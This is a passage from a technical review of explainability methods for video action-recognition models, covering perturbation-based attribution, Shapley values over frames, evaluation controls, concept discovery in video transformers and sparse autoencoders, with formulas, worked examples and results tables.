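| LOCO | One region | about 200 | 0.328 | 0.718 | 43% |
| Occlusion sensitivity | One block | 1,183 | 0.379 | 0.639 | 27% |
| Univariate predictors | All regions but one | about 200 | 0.502 | 0.592 | 20% |

LIME did best on deletion and insertion. The last column reverses part of the order, with LOCO ahead of LIME by 13 clips to 7, but it covers only 30 clips. Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that such location tests reflect the network more than the explanation. In a clip of cricket bowling, several methods highlighted the wicket, which lies outside the box around the bowler but may well be what the network used.

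Gaya-Morey and colleagues used the same kind of blur to build the six maps and to score them, so the deletion and insertion scores are biased towards maps fitted to the model's response to blur.

Whether removal confirms a heat map depends on the map and the network. Saliency tubes build a map from a convolutional network's last activations in under five seconds. On the network TPN, their deletion score was 0.170, between LIME's 0.150 and RISE's 0.179. On TANet, the gradient-based Grad-CAM scored 0.318 and LIME scored 0.169. Neither of the quick methods, saliency tubes and Grad-CAM, could run on TimeSformer, so how well attention maps would have done there is unknown from this comparison.

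### What the replacement leaves behind

A blurred patch and a copied frame remove different things. For a clip of a door swinging open, the main options are:

| Replacement | What the model loses | What is unusual about the new clip |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or average colour | Appearance and movement in that place | Flat areas and sudden flashes |
| Blur | Fine detail; large shapes can still be seen moving | Soft patches among sharp ones |
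| Copy of the nearest kept frame | Movement, and whatever only the removed frame showed | A still stretch followed by a jump |
| Shorter clip | Everything in the removed frames | Fewer frames and bigger steps between them |

Freezing a clip by copying one frame over later ones removes the appearance of the replaced frames as well as the later movement. Suppose four frames show a door shut, ajar, half open and open. Copying the second frame over the last two leaves the door ajar to the end. If the model's confidence in "opening a door" then falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the cause could be the missing movement or the missing view of the open door. Freezing isolates movement better when the frames look much alike, as with a spinning key or a hand stirring soup.

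Blur has the opposite weakness because it can remove detail but leave motion visible. A heavily blurred door may still appear as a pale rectangle that narrows from frame to frame, so the model can use the swinging motion even though the handle and hinges are no longer visible.

### Dividing the score among the frames

Removing frames one at a time has the same trouble with redundant evidence as gradients do. If either of two identical frames is enough for a confidence of 0.8, both appear unimportant. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players, handles this case by giving each frame 0.4. It averages what frame $i$ adds to every possible selection $S$ of the other frames:

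$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

$X$ is the set of all frames and $f(S)$ is the class score when the model receives only the frames in $S$, in their original order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the frames in $S$ come before frame $i$ in a random ordering of all the frames.

Take a clip with three frames: a shut door, a passer-by blocking the view, and an open door. Suppose the scores for "opening a door" are:

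| Frames shown | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With three frames, the weights are 1/3 for the empty selection, 1/6 for each single frame and 1/3 for the pair. So

$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(0.2-0.1)+\tfrac16(0.2-0.1)+\tfrac16(0.8-0.3)+\tfrac13(0.7-0.2)=0.30,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac13(0.1-0.1)+\tfrac16(0.2-0.2)+\tfrac16(0.2-0.3)+\tfrac13(0.7-0.8)=-0.05,$$

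$$\phi_3=\tfrac13(0.3-0.1)+\tfrac16(0.8-0.2)+\tfrac16(0.2-0.1)+\tfrac13(0.7-0.2)=0.35.$$

The three values always add up to the full clip's score minus the score for no frames, which is 0.6 here. Removing one frame at a time would give 0.5, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.9, because the joint effect of the two door frames is counted in full for each of them.

But the Shapley values do not show that the model combined the frames. A model that starts at 0.1 and adds 0.30, −0.05 and 0.35 for whichever frames are present would have the same values. The difference appears only in the table of scores, where the frames showing the shut door and the open door raise the score by 0.1 and 0.2 separately but by 0.7 together.

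Price and Damen (2020, *Play Fair*) computed Shapley values for the frames of SSv2 clips. When they removed frames, they shortened the clip instead of filling the gaps with replacements. Since most models expect a fixed number of frames, they trained a small network for each length from one to eight frames, using features from an existing model, and averaged the outputs over lengths. They used the class frequencies in the training set as the score for an empty clip. The exact calculation for a 49-frame clip would need about $10^{14}$ evaluations, but they needed only 49,000 because they sampled subsets of frames.

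They explained two models, neither of which is a transformer. TSN aggregates scores computed frame by frame, while TRN learns relations between frames. On TSN, the Shapley values correlated at 0.89 with Grad-CAM and 0.85 with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. On TRN, the correlations fell to 0.56 and 0.60. This fits the example above, since methods tend to agree when a model scores each frame separately and to diverge when it relates frames to one another. In a clip of someone closing a cupboard, the Shapley values highlighted the first frame, with the door open, and the frame in which it had just shut. The two gradient methods highlighted only the first.

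On average, four of the eight frames lowered TRN's score for the correct class. When Price and Damen dropped the four frames with the lowest Shapley values, accuracy rose by 20 percent, compared with 8 percent when they used Grad-CAM's ranking and 7 percent with integrated gradients. They point out that some gain is expected, because they computed the attributions for the correct label, which the model would not have in practice. The comparison between methods is fairer, since all three had that advantage. For "plugging something into something", the late frames counted most, because they rule out the similar class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again.

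### Scoring a ranking

The same table of scores can test a ranking. The Shapley order is frame 3, frame 1, frame 2. Deleting in that order gives 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac{0.7}{2}+0.2+0.1+\tfrac{0.1}{2}\right)=0.23 .$$

Inserting the frames in the same order gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, with an area of 0.50. The reverse order, which begins with the passer-by, has a deletion score of 0.50 and an insertion score of 0.23. The two scores swap because inserting the best frames first produces the same altered clips as deleting the worst frames first. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives each ranking a single number, 0.27 for the Shapley order and −0.27 for its reverse.

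Some methods search directly for a mask that does well on such tests. Extremal perturbation, designed for images and later extended to video, looks for the mask $M$ that keeps the model most confident while leaving a fixed share $a$ of the pixels sharp:

$$M^*=\arg\max_M\; f_c(M\otimes X)-\lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(M)-r_a\rVert^2 .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for blurring the clip $X$ wherever the mask is low, and $r_a$ is a list of zeros and ones in which a fraction $a$ are ones. STEP, a version for video, added a penalty that makes the mask smooth across space and time. *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2021) smoothed the masks further by filtering frequencies out of the gradients, so that the highlighted area would stay on a moving gymnast instead of flickering.

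Lin and colleagues measured this consistency as overlap with hand-drawn boxes around the actor, which favors masks that look plausible. On the convolutional network TSM, their masks overlapped the boxes by 74.6 percent and preserved 71.0 percent accuracy. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, preserved 74.8 percent accuracy with 17.4 percent overlap. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model may ignore the actor in some frames, in which case a steady mask would be inaccurate.

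### Separate masks for where and when

*Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a single mask over pixels and frames can't show whether a model recognized an action from the objects in view or from the movement. For example, a kitchen robot's model might identify "put down plate" by the plate or by the downward movement. It would fail when a hand hides the plate if it relied on the plate, and when someone lowers a lid if it relied on the movement. A combined mask marks a region if either kind of evidence matters there, and a single insertion curve measures only how much confidence the two kinds restore together.

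Their method learns two masks for a trained model. The appearance mask $M_a$ has a value for every pixel in every frame, and the motion mask has one value $m_t$ per frame. With $\tilde x$ as a heavily blurred copy of the clip $x$, the altered clip $\hat x$ is

$$x'_t=M_{a,t}\odot x_t+(1-M_{a,t})\odot\tilde x_t,\qquad \hat x_t=\begin{cases}x'_t & \text{if } m_t>0.5\\ x'_{n(t)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

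where $n(t)$ is the nearest frame that the motion mask keeps. In one clip of pouring water, the mask kept frames 3 and 6 out of 0 to 7, in which a hand works the tap above a pot. The model then received frames 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6. All movement within the still stretches is gone, but one jump remains.

Optimisation takes 500 steps, about 12 seconds per clip. The objective rewards confidence in the original noun, which is meant to guide the appearance mask, and the original verb, which is meant to guide the motion mask. The size penalty applies only when a mask exceeds its budget, whereas STEP also penalises masks that fall short, which pushes them to fill the budget. A separation penalty discourages highlights in frozen frames, which the model never receives.

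To score the masks, Vasu and colleagues sweep each one separately. For appearance, they hold the unselected frames frozen, blur or restore pixels in order of $M_a$, and follow the noun's probability. For motion, they start from the clip with the appearance mask applied, freeze or unfreeze frames in order of $m_t$, and follow the verb's. EGTEA, a set of cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view, has labels for both. The results on 400 of its clips, with TSM before the slash and TimeSformer after it, were:

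| Method | Appearance deletion | Motion deletion | Appearance insertion | Motion insertion | Pixels kept (%) | Frames kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation plus frame mask | 0.41 / 0.24 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 51 / 51 | 62 / 62 |
| STEP plus frame mask | 0.46 / 0.37 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 61 / 69 | 82 / 83 |
| One combined mask | 0.43 / 0.36 | – | 0.81 / 0.78 | – | 20 / 18 | all |
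| Separate masks | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.88 | 12 / 11 | 38 / 34 |

The separate masks had the best deletion scores on both models while keeping the fewest pixels and frames. When only the selected evidence was left, the prediction stayed the same in 99 percent of clips. Removing what the motion mask selected and restoring the rest changed TimeSformer's prediction in 65 percent of clips, compared with 20 percent for STEP's frame mask.

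The motion results look stronger than they are. The separation penalty leaves the frames that the motion mask doesn't select blurred almost everywhere in the starting clip. When the sweep freezes the selected frames, it replaces them with copies of these blurred ones, so the verb's probability can collapse because there is little left to see. An ablation on TSM supports this explanation, since adding the separation penalty cut the motion deletion score from 0.48 to 0.08. Repeating the motion sweep on sharp frames would show how much of the effect depends on time.

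The noun and the verb also do not guide separate masks as cleanly as intended. Vasu and colleagues measured the gradients on 200 clips and found that, in the median clip, the noun influenced the motion mask 1.23 times as strongly as the verb did. They conclude that the method separates two ways of altering a clip but cannot force the model's own representations to separate.

Their method often loses on insertion, which they argue favours large masks. Once all the pixels in a small mask have been restored, the rest follow in arbitrary order, while a larger mask still has useful pixels left to restore. To test this, they built artificial masks in which 90 percent of the selected positions came from a gradient ranking and the rest were random. Growing such a mask from 5 to 60 percent of the clip raised its insertion score from 0.314 to 0.505, but improved its deletion score only from 0.242 to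 0.218. Both scores therefore favour large masks, but deletion does so less strongly.

SSv2 was harder because its labels, such as "pushing something from left to right", do not split into noun and verb. Vasu and colleagues therefore nudged the motion mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow. The selected frames preserved the prediction in only 13 percent of 200 clips with TSM, and in 41 percent with TimeSformer. When they turned the nudge off on 50 clips, the correlation between the TSM mask and the amount of flow was −0.21, compared with 0.37 with the nudge. Part of what the SSv2 masks show about motion therefore comes from the optical flow rather than the model.

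The method is more useful for finding classes that a model may recognize without motion. On EGTEA, the motion mask for "wash" kept an average of 0.8 of 8 frames while TSM's confidence stayed at about 90 percent, which suggests that a sink and running water are enough for the model to recognize the class. However, this result rests on five clips, and some movement may survive the mask because the published formula can still copy different frames into different positions when no frame passes the 0.5 threshold. Vasu and colleagues propose the right follow-up test, freezing the whole clip on one frame and checking whether the confidence holds.

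### Maps that ignore the model

A score of 0.20 means little without knowing what a worthless map would score. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested two such maps, one that always highlights the centre of the picture and one that is random. The paper's method explains VideoMamba, a state-space model, which has no attention and instead processes tokens in sequence, updating a fixed-size state. READ calculates what each token contributed to the state that the classifier uses. The test protocol also applies to transformers, although this calculation does not.

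The protocol separately scores rankings of whole frames, of patches within each frame, and of all patches across all frames. For each ranking, the experimenters insert and delete the top 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 14/16, then subtract the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. They do this twice, once filling the removed parts with the clip's mean and once dropping their tokens, which shortens the sequence the model processes.

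Two further checks concern the maps themselves. One randomises all the model's weights and correlates the new map with the old. A map that barely changes reflects the picture rather than anything the model learned. The other compares the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up. With mean filling on SSv2, the mid-sized VideoMamba gave these results:

| Map | Frames | Patches within frames | All patches | Hottest point on hand or object | Correlation after randomising weights | Correlation with runner-up's map |
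|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | −0.010 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | −0.025 | −0.031 | −0.031 | 44% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.281 | 0.302 | 66% | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.205 | 0.217 | 70% | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.451 | 0.474 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.364 | 0.390 | 81% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Pointing at the centre hit a hand or object as often as integrated gradients did and more often than Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. Location tests without this control can therefore make a poor map look good. The randomisation check rules out little, because all four real methods passed it and integrated gradients did best even though it ranked the evidence worst. The last column is a more demanding test for transformers, since raw attention and rollout produce the same map for every class and would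 score 1.00.

MambaLRP, which passes relevance back through the network, beat READ on SSv2, but READ ranked whole frames better on COIN, a set of instructional videos (0.298 against 0.253), and slightly better on Kinetics-400. The winner can also depend on the kind of removal. In one variant of READ, Trędowicz and colleagues weakened the step that suppresses patches with conflicting evidence. On SSv2, this change improved the ranking of all patches by 6.4 standardised units under mean filling but worsened it by 4.1 when they dropped the tokens.

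They also checked whether the maps favour a position in the clip regardless of its content. On Kinetics-400, Layer-CAM's hottest frame was the first one in 87 percent of clips, MambaLRP's in 67 percent and READ's in 28 percent, against 6 percent by chance. VideoMamba reads the first frame's tokens last in one of its two passes, just before the classifier reads the state. The same preference appeared with pure noise as input. For the SSv2 model, MambaLRP's frame scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the frame number, against 0.07 for READ. The noise test takes little compute and would suit video language models too, since their causal attention also favours early frames.

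### Replacing the attention weights

Another approach is to leave the clip unchanged and alter the weights behind the explanation. Rizzo, Conati and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models*. They studied colour constancy, the task of estimating the colour of the light in a clip's last frame so that a camera can correct for it. Their networks combine convolutional and recurrent layers with a module that weights image regions, frames or both. The weights came from attention, from "confidence" (an extra channel learned along with the image features), or from a mixture of the two. Combining these options gave nine models, and they ran two tests on them, adapted from Wiegreffe and Pinter's work on text.

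The first test replaced the learned weights with random ones. The error rose significantly in all nine models, so all of them depended on the weights. The second test repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's transplant of trained weights into a simpler model, whose layers in this case cannot relate neighbouring places or moments. To pass, the simpler model had to perform better with the transplanted weights than with its own, and better than the full model with random weights. Only three models passed, and all of them used confidence over places. The models that relied on attention alone or weighted only frames all failed.

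Rizzo and colleagues conclude that attention is not faithful here, but their second test is a peculiar standard. It measures whether the attention weights help a different network, while the first test, which all the attention models passed, concerns the network the weights came from. The evidence is also limited to one task and 600 short videos. Attention is optional in these models, and the rest of the network can work around it, whereas in a video transformer it is the only route between distant tokens.

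### Clips the model was never trained on

In any test that alters the clip, as with insertion and deletion scores, the model's output may fall because the altered clip is strange. Some of the results above support this objection. Blurring all regions but one gave the worst maps in the REVEX comparison, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues think the clips were so damaged that the model could not recover its prediction even when the decisive region was left clear. Researchers disagree about frozen frames. Price and Damen count duplicated frames among the unnatural inputs that can cause uncharacteristic responses. Vasu and colleagues prefer frozen frames because the alternatives seem worse: blank frames look unlike any video, shuffling creates false movements, and blending leaves ghost images.

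Gentler replacements help to some extent. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that covering any region in black disturbed the models so much that they could not recognise the action, while blur with faded edges gave usable maps. But a gentle replacement may leave the evidence in place, as with the blurred door that still swings.

Another approach is to train the model on incomplete input. Training a separate model for every possible subset of a clip's eight frames would take 255 models, but Price and Damen's scheme needs only one small network per clip length. The scheme uses the same networks to predict and to explain, so its explanations apply to the system that made the prediction, but not directly to an existing TimeSformer. Dropping tokens is easier with transformers, because attention accepts any number of tokens and the remaining ones keep their position codes. Dropping tokens may suit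 VideoMAE best, since its pre-training hides at least 90 percent of the clip, although later training on complete clips could undo the benefit.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues recommend measuring how much random removals lower a model's performance, to account for the effect of the altered clips' strangeness. If blurring the top-ranked quarter of a clip lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, and blurring a random quarter lowers it to 0.5, only 0.2 of the 0.6 drop can be credited to the ranking. This correction is approximate because blur in the middle of the picture does more damage than blur in a corner, so a centre map is a useful second control.

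## What concepts can be found inside a trained video transformer?

Attribution maps are local explanations, so someone would have to study hundreds of them and decide what the highlighted regions have in common before concluding that a model recognises "opening a door" by the hand on the handle. Concept-based methods are designed to give a global explanation directly, in units that people can recognise, such as an object, a body part or a phase of an action.

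Researchers look for concepts in a trained video transformer in two ways. Some choose a concept in advance, collect examples of it and test whether the model's output is sensitive to it. Others group or decompose the activations without labels, then watch the clips to see what each group has in common. This second method can find concepts the researcher hadn't thought to test for, but a person has to name each group. Naming is riskier in video, because a concept that looks like movement to someone watching the clip may come from a model that never compares two frames.

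### Testing a concept chosen in advance

*Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) adapted an image method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to video, partly because Grad-CAM gave inconsistent results on a Video Swin network trained on Kinetics-400. In one clip of "playing tennis", the heatmap highlighted the moving rackets, but in another it highlighted the court and missed the players.

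To test a concept, the experimenter runs examples of it and a set of comparison clips through the network and records the activations $a$ of one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, is the concept activation vector. For a clip $x$ of class $c$, the concept's influence on the class score $y_c$ is the directional derivative

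$$S_c(x)=\nabla_a\, y_c(x)\cdot v .$$

A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's clips with a positive value. If 24 of 30 tennis clips have one, the concept scores 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every clip scores 1.

A linear classifier returns some direction for any two sets of clips, even if that direction separates them badly. Saha and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with ten other random sets and applied a significance test. Their moving concepts passed the test, while random concepts failed. They also tested concepts in groups, fitting each direction to separate one concept from all the others in the group. This helps with concepts that often occur together, such as players and rackets, but each score then depends on which other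 concepts are in the group.

The study made its concept examples by running an object detector on tennis clips and cutting out people, rackets and balls. Each example of a static concept was a single cut-out repeated to make a clip. Each example of a moving concept followed one object from frame to frame, showing only the region around it, with padding in the frames where it was smaller. The study used 25 to 30 clips per concept and 30 tennis clips, and computed scores at three layers.

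The static concepts were hard to tell apart from a random one, especially in the early layers, and the random concept kept some importance right up to the last layer. The gap between the moving concepts and the random concept grew with depth, until the random one had almost no importance. When Saha and colleagues compared still and moving versions of the same object, the moving version was more important in most layers and the only one that mattered in the last layer.

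So the late layers of Video Swin respond to something present in tracked objects but not in repeated stills, though it may not be movement. A tracked racket appears from many angles instead of one, and its padding grows and shrinks with its apparent size. Because the cut-out follows the racket and keeps it centred, the racket's movement across the picture is largely missing from the "moving" examples. The direction might encode only that the clip changes from frame to frame, which is true of nearly every clip in Kinetics-400 and could raise the scores of many classes besides tennis.

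Two controls would narrow this down. Shuffling the frames of the tracked clips would keep all the views but remove the smooth movement. Scoring the moving racket on an unrelated class, such as one about dining, would show whether the effect has anything to do with tennis. The result covers only one class in one network. The people who collected the examples named the concept "movement of a tennis racket", but the classifier fits whatever distinguishes those examples from the rest.

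### From regions to concepts

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, look for concepts without using labels. They argue that the concepts in a video model aren't known beforehand, and that labelling them densely in video would be difficult even if they were. Their algorithm, Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), needs only a trained model and about 30 clips. It analyses each attention head in every layer separately, using the head's keys, which earlier work had found to cluster well.

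The first step divides each clip into about a dozen tubelets. A tubelet here is a region followed through time, unlike the fixed block of pixels that becomes a token. Image methods had divided the picture itself into random crops or patches of similar colour. Kowal and colleagues instead group tokens with similar features, using an algorithm called SLIC that also weighs how close the tokens are in space and time and keeps each region connected. If a head gives the hand similar keys in every frame, the hand becomes one tubelet. The method then averages the keys in each tubelet into one vector.

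The second step groups the tubelets of all clips, about 360 per head. With one tubelet per column of a matrix $T$, it solves

$$\min_{G\ge 0,\;C\ge 0}\;\lVert T-TGC\rVert^2 .$$

Each column of $TG$ is a weighted average of tubelets and is the centre of one concept. The matrix $C$ shows how strongly each concept is present in each tubelet. This method is convex non-negative matrix factorisation. The ordinary version, common in work on images, requires data without negative numbers, but transformer activations include them.

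At this point a concept is a set of masks, such as "concept 7 of head 8 in layer 5", and it has no name. The next step measures how much the model depends on it. Masking a single concept barely lowers the performance, because evidence is often redundant across heads, as it is across frames. Kowal and colleagues therefore mask many randomly chosen concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and repeat this 4,000 times or more. The importance of concept $c_i$ is

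$$s_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[D(\tilde y,y)-D(\hat y_k,y)\bigr]\,\mathbb 1[c_i\in \mathcal C^k],$$

where $D$ measures performance against the correct answer $y$, $\tilde y$ is the output without masking, $\hat y_k$ is the output in run $k$, and the last factor is 1 if run $k$ masked the concept and 0 otherwise.

Suppose concepts A and B carry the same evidence for "opening a door" and C carries none. The model's confidence is 0.9 as long as A or B remains and 0.1 when both are gone. Masking A and B together therefore lowers the confidence by 0.8, while masking either of the other two pairs doesn't change it. Over the three runs, A and B each score 0.27 and C scores 0.

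Kowal and colleagues checked the ranking with deletion scores based on performance, removing concepts instead of parts of the clip. They did this for VideoMAE, fine-tuned to classify SSv2 actions, and for TCOW, a model that tracks an object even while another object hides it:

| Regions and ranking | TCOW, most important first (lower is better) | TCOW, least important first (higher is better) | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
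|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, masked one at a time | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops, random masking of many | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| Feature-space tubelets, random masking of many | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

For VideoMAE, most of the improvement came from masking many concepts together. For TCOW, it came mainly from drawing the regions in feature space.

The same scores can rank whole heads, which Kowal and colleagues did for six SSv2 classes in which something spills or overflows. Removing the least important third of VideoMAE's heads raised accuracy on those classes from 37.1 to 41.4 percent and cut computation from 180.5 to 121.5 billion operations per clip. With half the heads removed, accuracy was 37.8 percent. They attribute the gain to removing concepts irrelevant to spilling. This is plausible, but a pruned model that predicted "spilling"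 more often would also do better on clips that all show spills. Accuracy on the other 168 classes, or the rate at which the pruned model mistakes ordinary pouring for spilling, would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the result is not evidence about what any concept means, because pruning uses only the scores.

### Concepts shared between models

To find out whether different models arrive at the same concepts, Kowal and colleagues compared TCOW, the fine-tuned VideoMAE, a VideoMAE trained only to fill in masked video, and InternVideo, which learned from video and image-text pairs. They call a match a Rosetta concept. The score for a group of $D$ concepts, one from each model, is the overlap of their masks $B$ on the same clips:

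$$R=\frac{|B^1\cap B^2\cap\dots\cap B^D|}{|B^1\cup B^2\cup\dots\cup B^D|}.$$

They kept only the most important 15 percent of concepts from each model and required an overlap above 15 percent. On two classes, "rolling something across a flat surface" and "dropping something behind something", they found 40 groups shared by all four models. The mean overlap was 17.1 percent, against 0.6 percent for all possible groups. Four masks of ten patches each would score only 20 percent if they had five patches in common and differed in all the others, so 17 percent is a better match than it sounds.

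The comparison with 0.6 percent is less informative, because the 40 groups were the ones that had passed the threshold. A better baseline would be the number of groups that pass when one of the models is untrained. Overlap also measures where concepts are active, not what they encode. Two heads that both respond to the lower left of the picture match perfectly, whatever else they do. Many of the shared concepts in early layers were like this, dividing the clip into connected blocks of space and time regardless of content.

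In the middle layers, all four models had concepts that followed individual objects, and all except TCOW, which was trained on synthetic scenes, had concepts that followed hands. The deep layers had more specific concepts. In three models, a concept marked a container before an object dropped into it, and in two models, a concept marked a held object until the hand let go. Even the VideoMAE trained without labels had such concepts.

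For the class "dropping something into something", the most important concept in the fine-tuned VideoMAE covered the object until its release, then both the object and the container. The second most important concept covered a ring formed by the container, leaving out the object inside. Kowal and colleagues propose that the model uses these concepts to distinguish dropping *into* from dropping *behind* or *in front of*.

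All these descriptions come from people watching the masks, and the more dramatic ones go beyond what the masks establish. A track shows that the head gives an object similar keys in successive frames. An image model that recognises a cup in each frame separately would do the same, and the clustering step would connect the results into a smooth track. "Container before the drop" could also be detected from single frames, although the name suggests anticipation. Frames before the drop look different from those after it because they show a hand above an empty bowl, so a feature for "hand above bowl" would switch off at the right moment without using any other frame.

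A hidden object is a better test of whether a concept uses temporal information. When one of several similar pots covers a ball, a single frame does not show which pot to follow, so a concept that marks the right one must draw on other frames. TCOW has to solve this problem, and Kowal and colleagues compared its concepts with the true outlines in synthetic scenes. Agreement was best for the containers, which stay in view. The best concept for them overlapped the true outlines by 73.8 percent, close to the 78.2 percent of TCOW's own output. Agreement was worst for the target object they hide, where the case for temporal information would be strongest. The overlap there was 19.2 percent, compared with 36.8 percent for TCOW's output and 3.0 percent for concepts found with random crops.

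The concepts track ordinary objects well enough to be useful. On a standard benchmark for outlining objects in video, concepts from three models not trained for that task overlapped the correct outlines by 43 to 46 percent. The overlap rose to 67 to 68 percent after a segmentation model sharpened the edges.

Kowal's dissertation, *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time* (2025), describes the evidence on universality as limited. Kowal writes that the lack of suitable labelled video was a main reason for making VTCD unsupervised, and that it also makes VTCD's concepts hard to validate. He suggests learning one joint concept space instead of matching separate ones afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with a separate decoder for each model, which reconstructs that model's activations from a single shared set of concept activations, so the matching happens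 during training.

### Sparse autoencoders

VTCD assigns whole regions to concepts, but a single token usually carries several kinds of information. A token at the door's edge may encode the edge, the nearby hand and its place in the picture, all mixed together in the same 768 numbers. Looking at the numbers one by one does not help, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It rewrites the activation vector $x$ as a much longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

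$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x-b)+b_e\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_d z+b,\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction. The first term of the loss $\mathcal L$ penalises reconstruction errors, and the second is the sum of the activations multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that this weight pushes the network to describe each vector with as few features as possible. With $\lambda=0.1$, two features with activations of 2 and 1 and an error of 0.10 give a loss of 0.40. Five features whose activations sum to 5, with an error of 0.02, give a loss of 0.52, so training favours the two-feature description despite its larger error.

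This loss does not measure whether people can understand the features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, features may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another if the settings are wrong, and describing them in words is a separate task. Usually a person looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and describes what they share. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work on images that advises researchers not to rely on such examples alone, but also to alter the feature and observe what changes.

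### Features that flicker

A popular variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations of each token, setting the others to zero. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 6,144 features, of which 64 could be active per token, on 10,000 SSv2 clips. They used activations from VideoMAE and, for most of their results, from the image model DINOv2.

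On video, the cut-off can make features switch on and off between frames. Suppose a feature for "hand" ranks 64th in frame 3 with an activation of 0.51, just ahead of another feature at 0.50. In frame 4 the light shifts slightly and the two swap places. The "hand" feature drops from 0.51 to 0 although the hand has hardly changed, and it may return two frames later. Dokme and Vishwanath measured this with the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a feature's value in one frame and its value in the next. It was 0.435 for the raw DINOv2 activations and 0.277 for the TopK features, 36 percent lower.

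Smoothing the features afterwards did not solve the problem. A running average left the autocorrelation at 0.280 and cut the accuracy of an action classifier trained on the features from 19.1 to 7.1 percent. A lighter average lowered the autocorrelation to 0.210, which is unexpected because averaging neighbouring frames normally raises it.

Their own remedy changes the training. For a patch with features $z$, let $z^+$ be the features at the same place in the next frame. A contrastive term

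$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{z'}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z')/\tau)}$$

rewards similarity between the two, compared with the similarity to all candidates $z'$ in the batch, which include $z^+$ and patches from other places and clips. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the term distinguishes them. With $\tau=0.1$, a similarity of 0.9 to the next frame and of 0.3 and 0.2 to two other patches gives a loss of 0.003. If a flicker reduces the first similarity to 0.3, the loss is 0.86. The other patches are there to stop the network from making all features the same everywhere.

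Some versions also train a nested "Matryoshka" dictionary, in which the first fifth of the features must be able to reconstruct the activations alone. The results for DINOv2 were:

| Representation | Variance explained | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Action classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard TopK | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| With contrastive term | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
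| With contrastive term and nested dictionary | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The contrastive term alone recovered only about a seventh of the lost autocorrelation. With the nested dictionary and the right tuning, the features became steadier than the raw activations but explained much less of the variance. A version that also paired neighbouring patches within a frame gave the best classification result, 21.3 percent, which is 3.9 points higher than the result for the raw activations.

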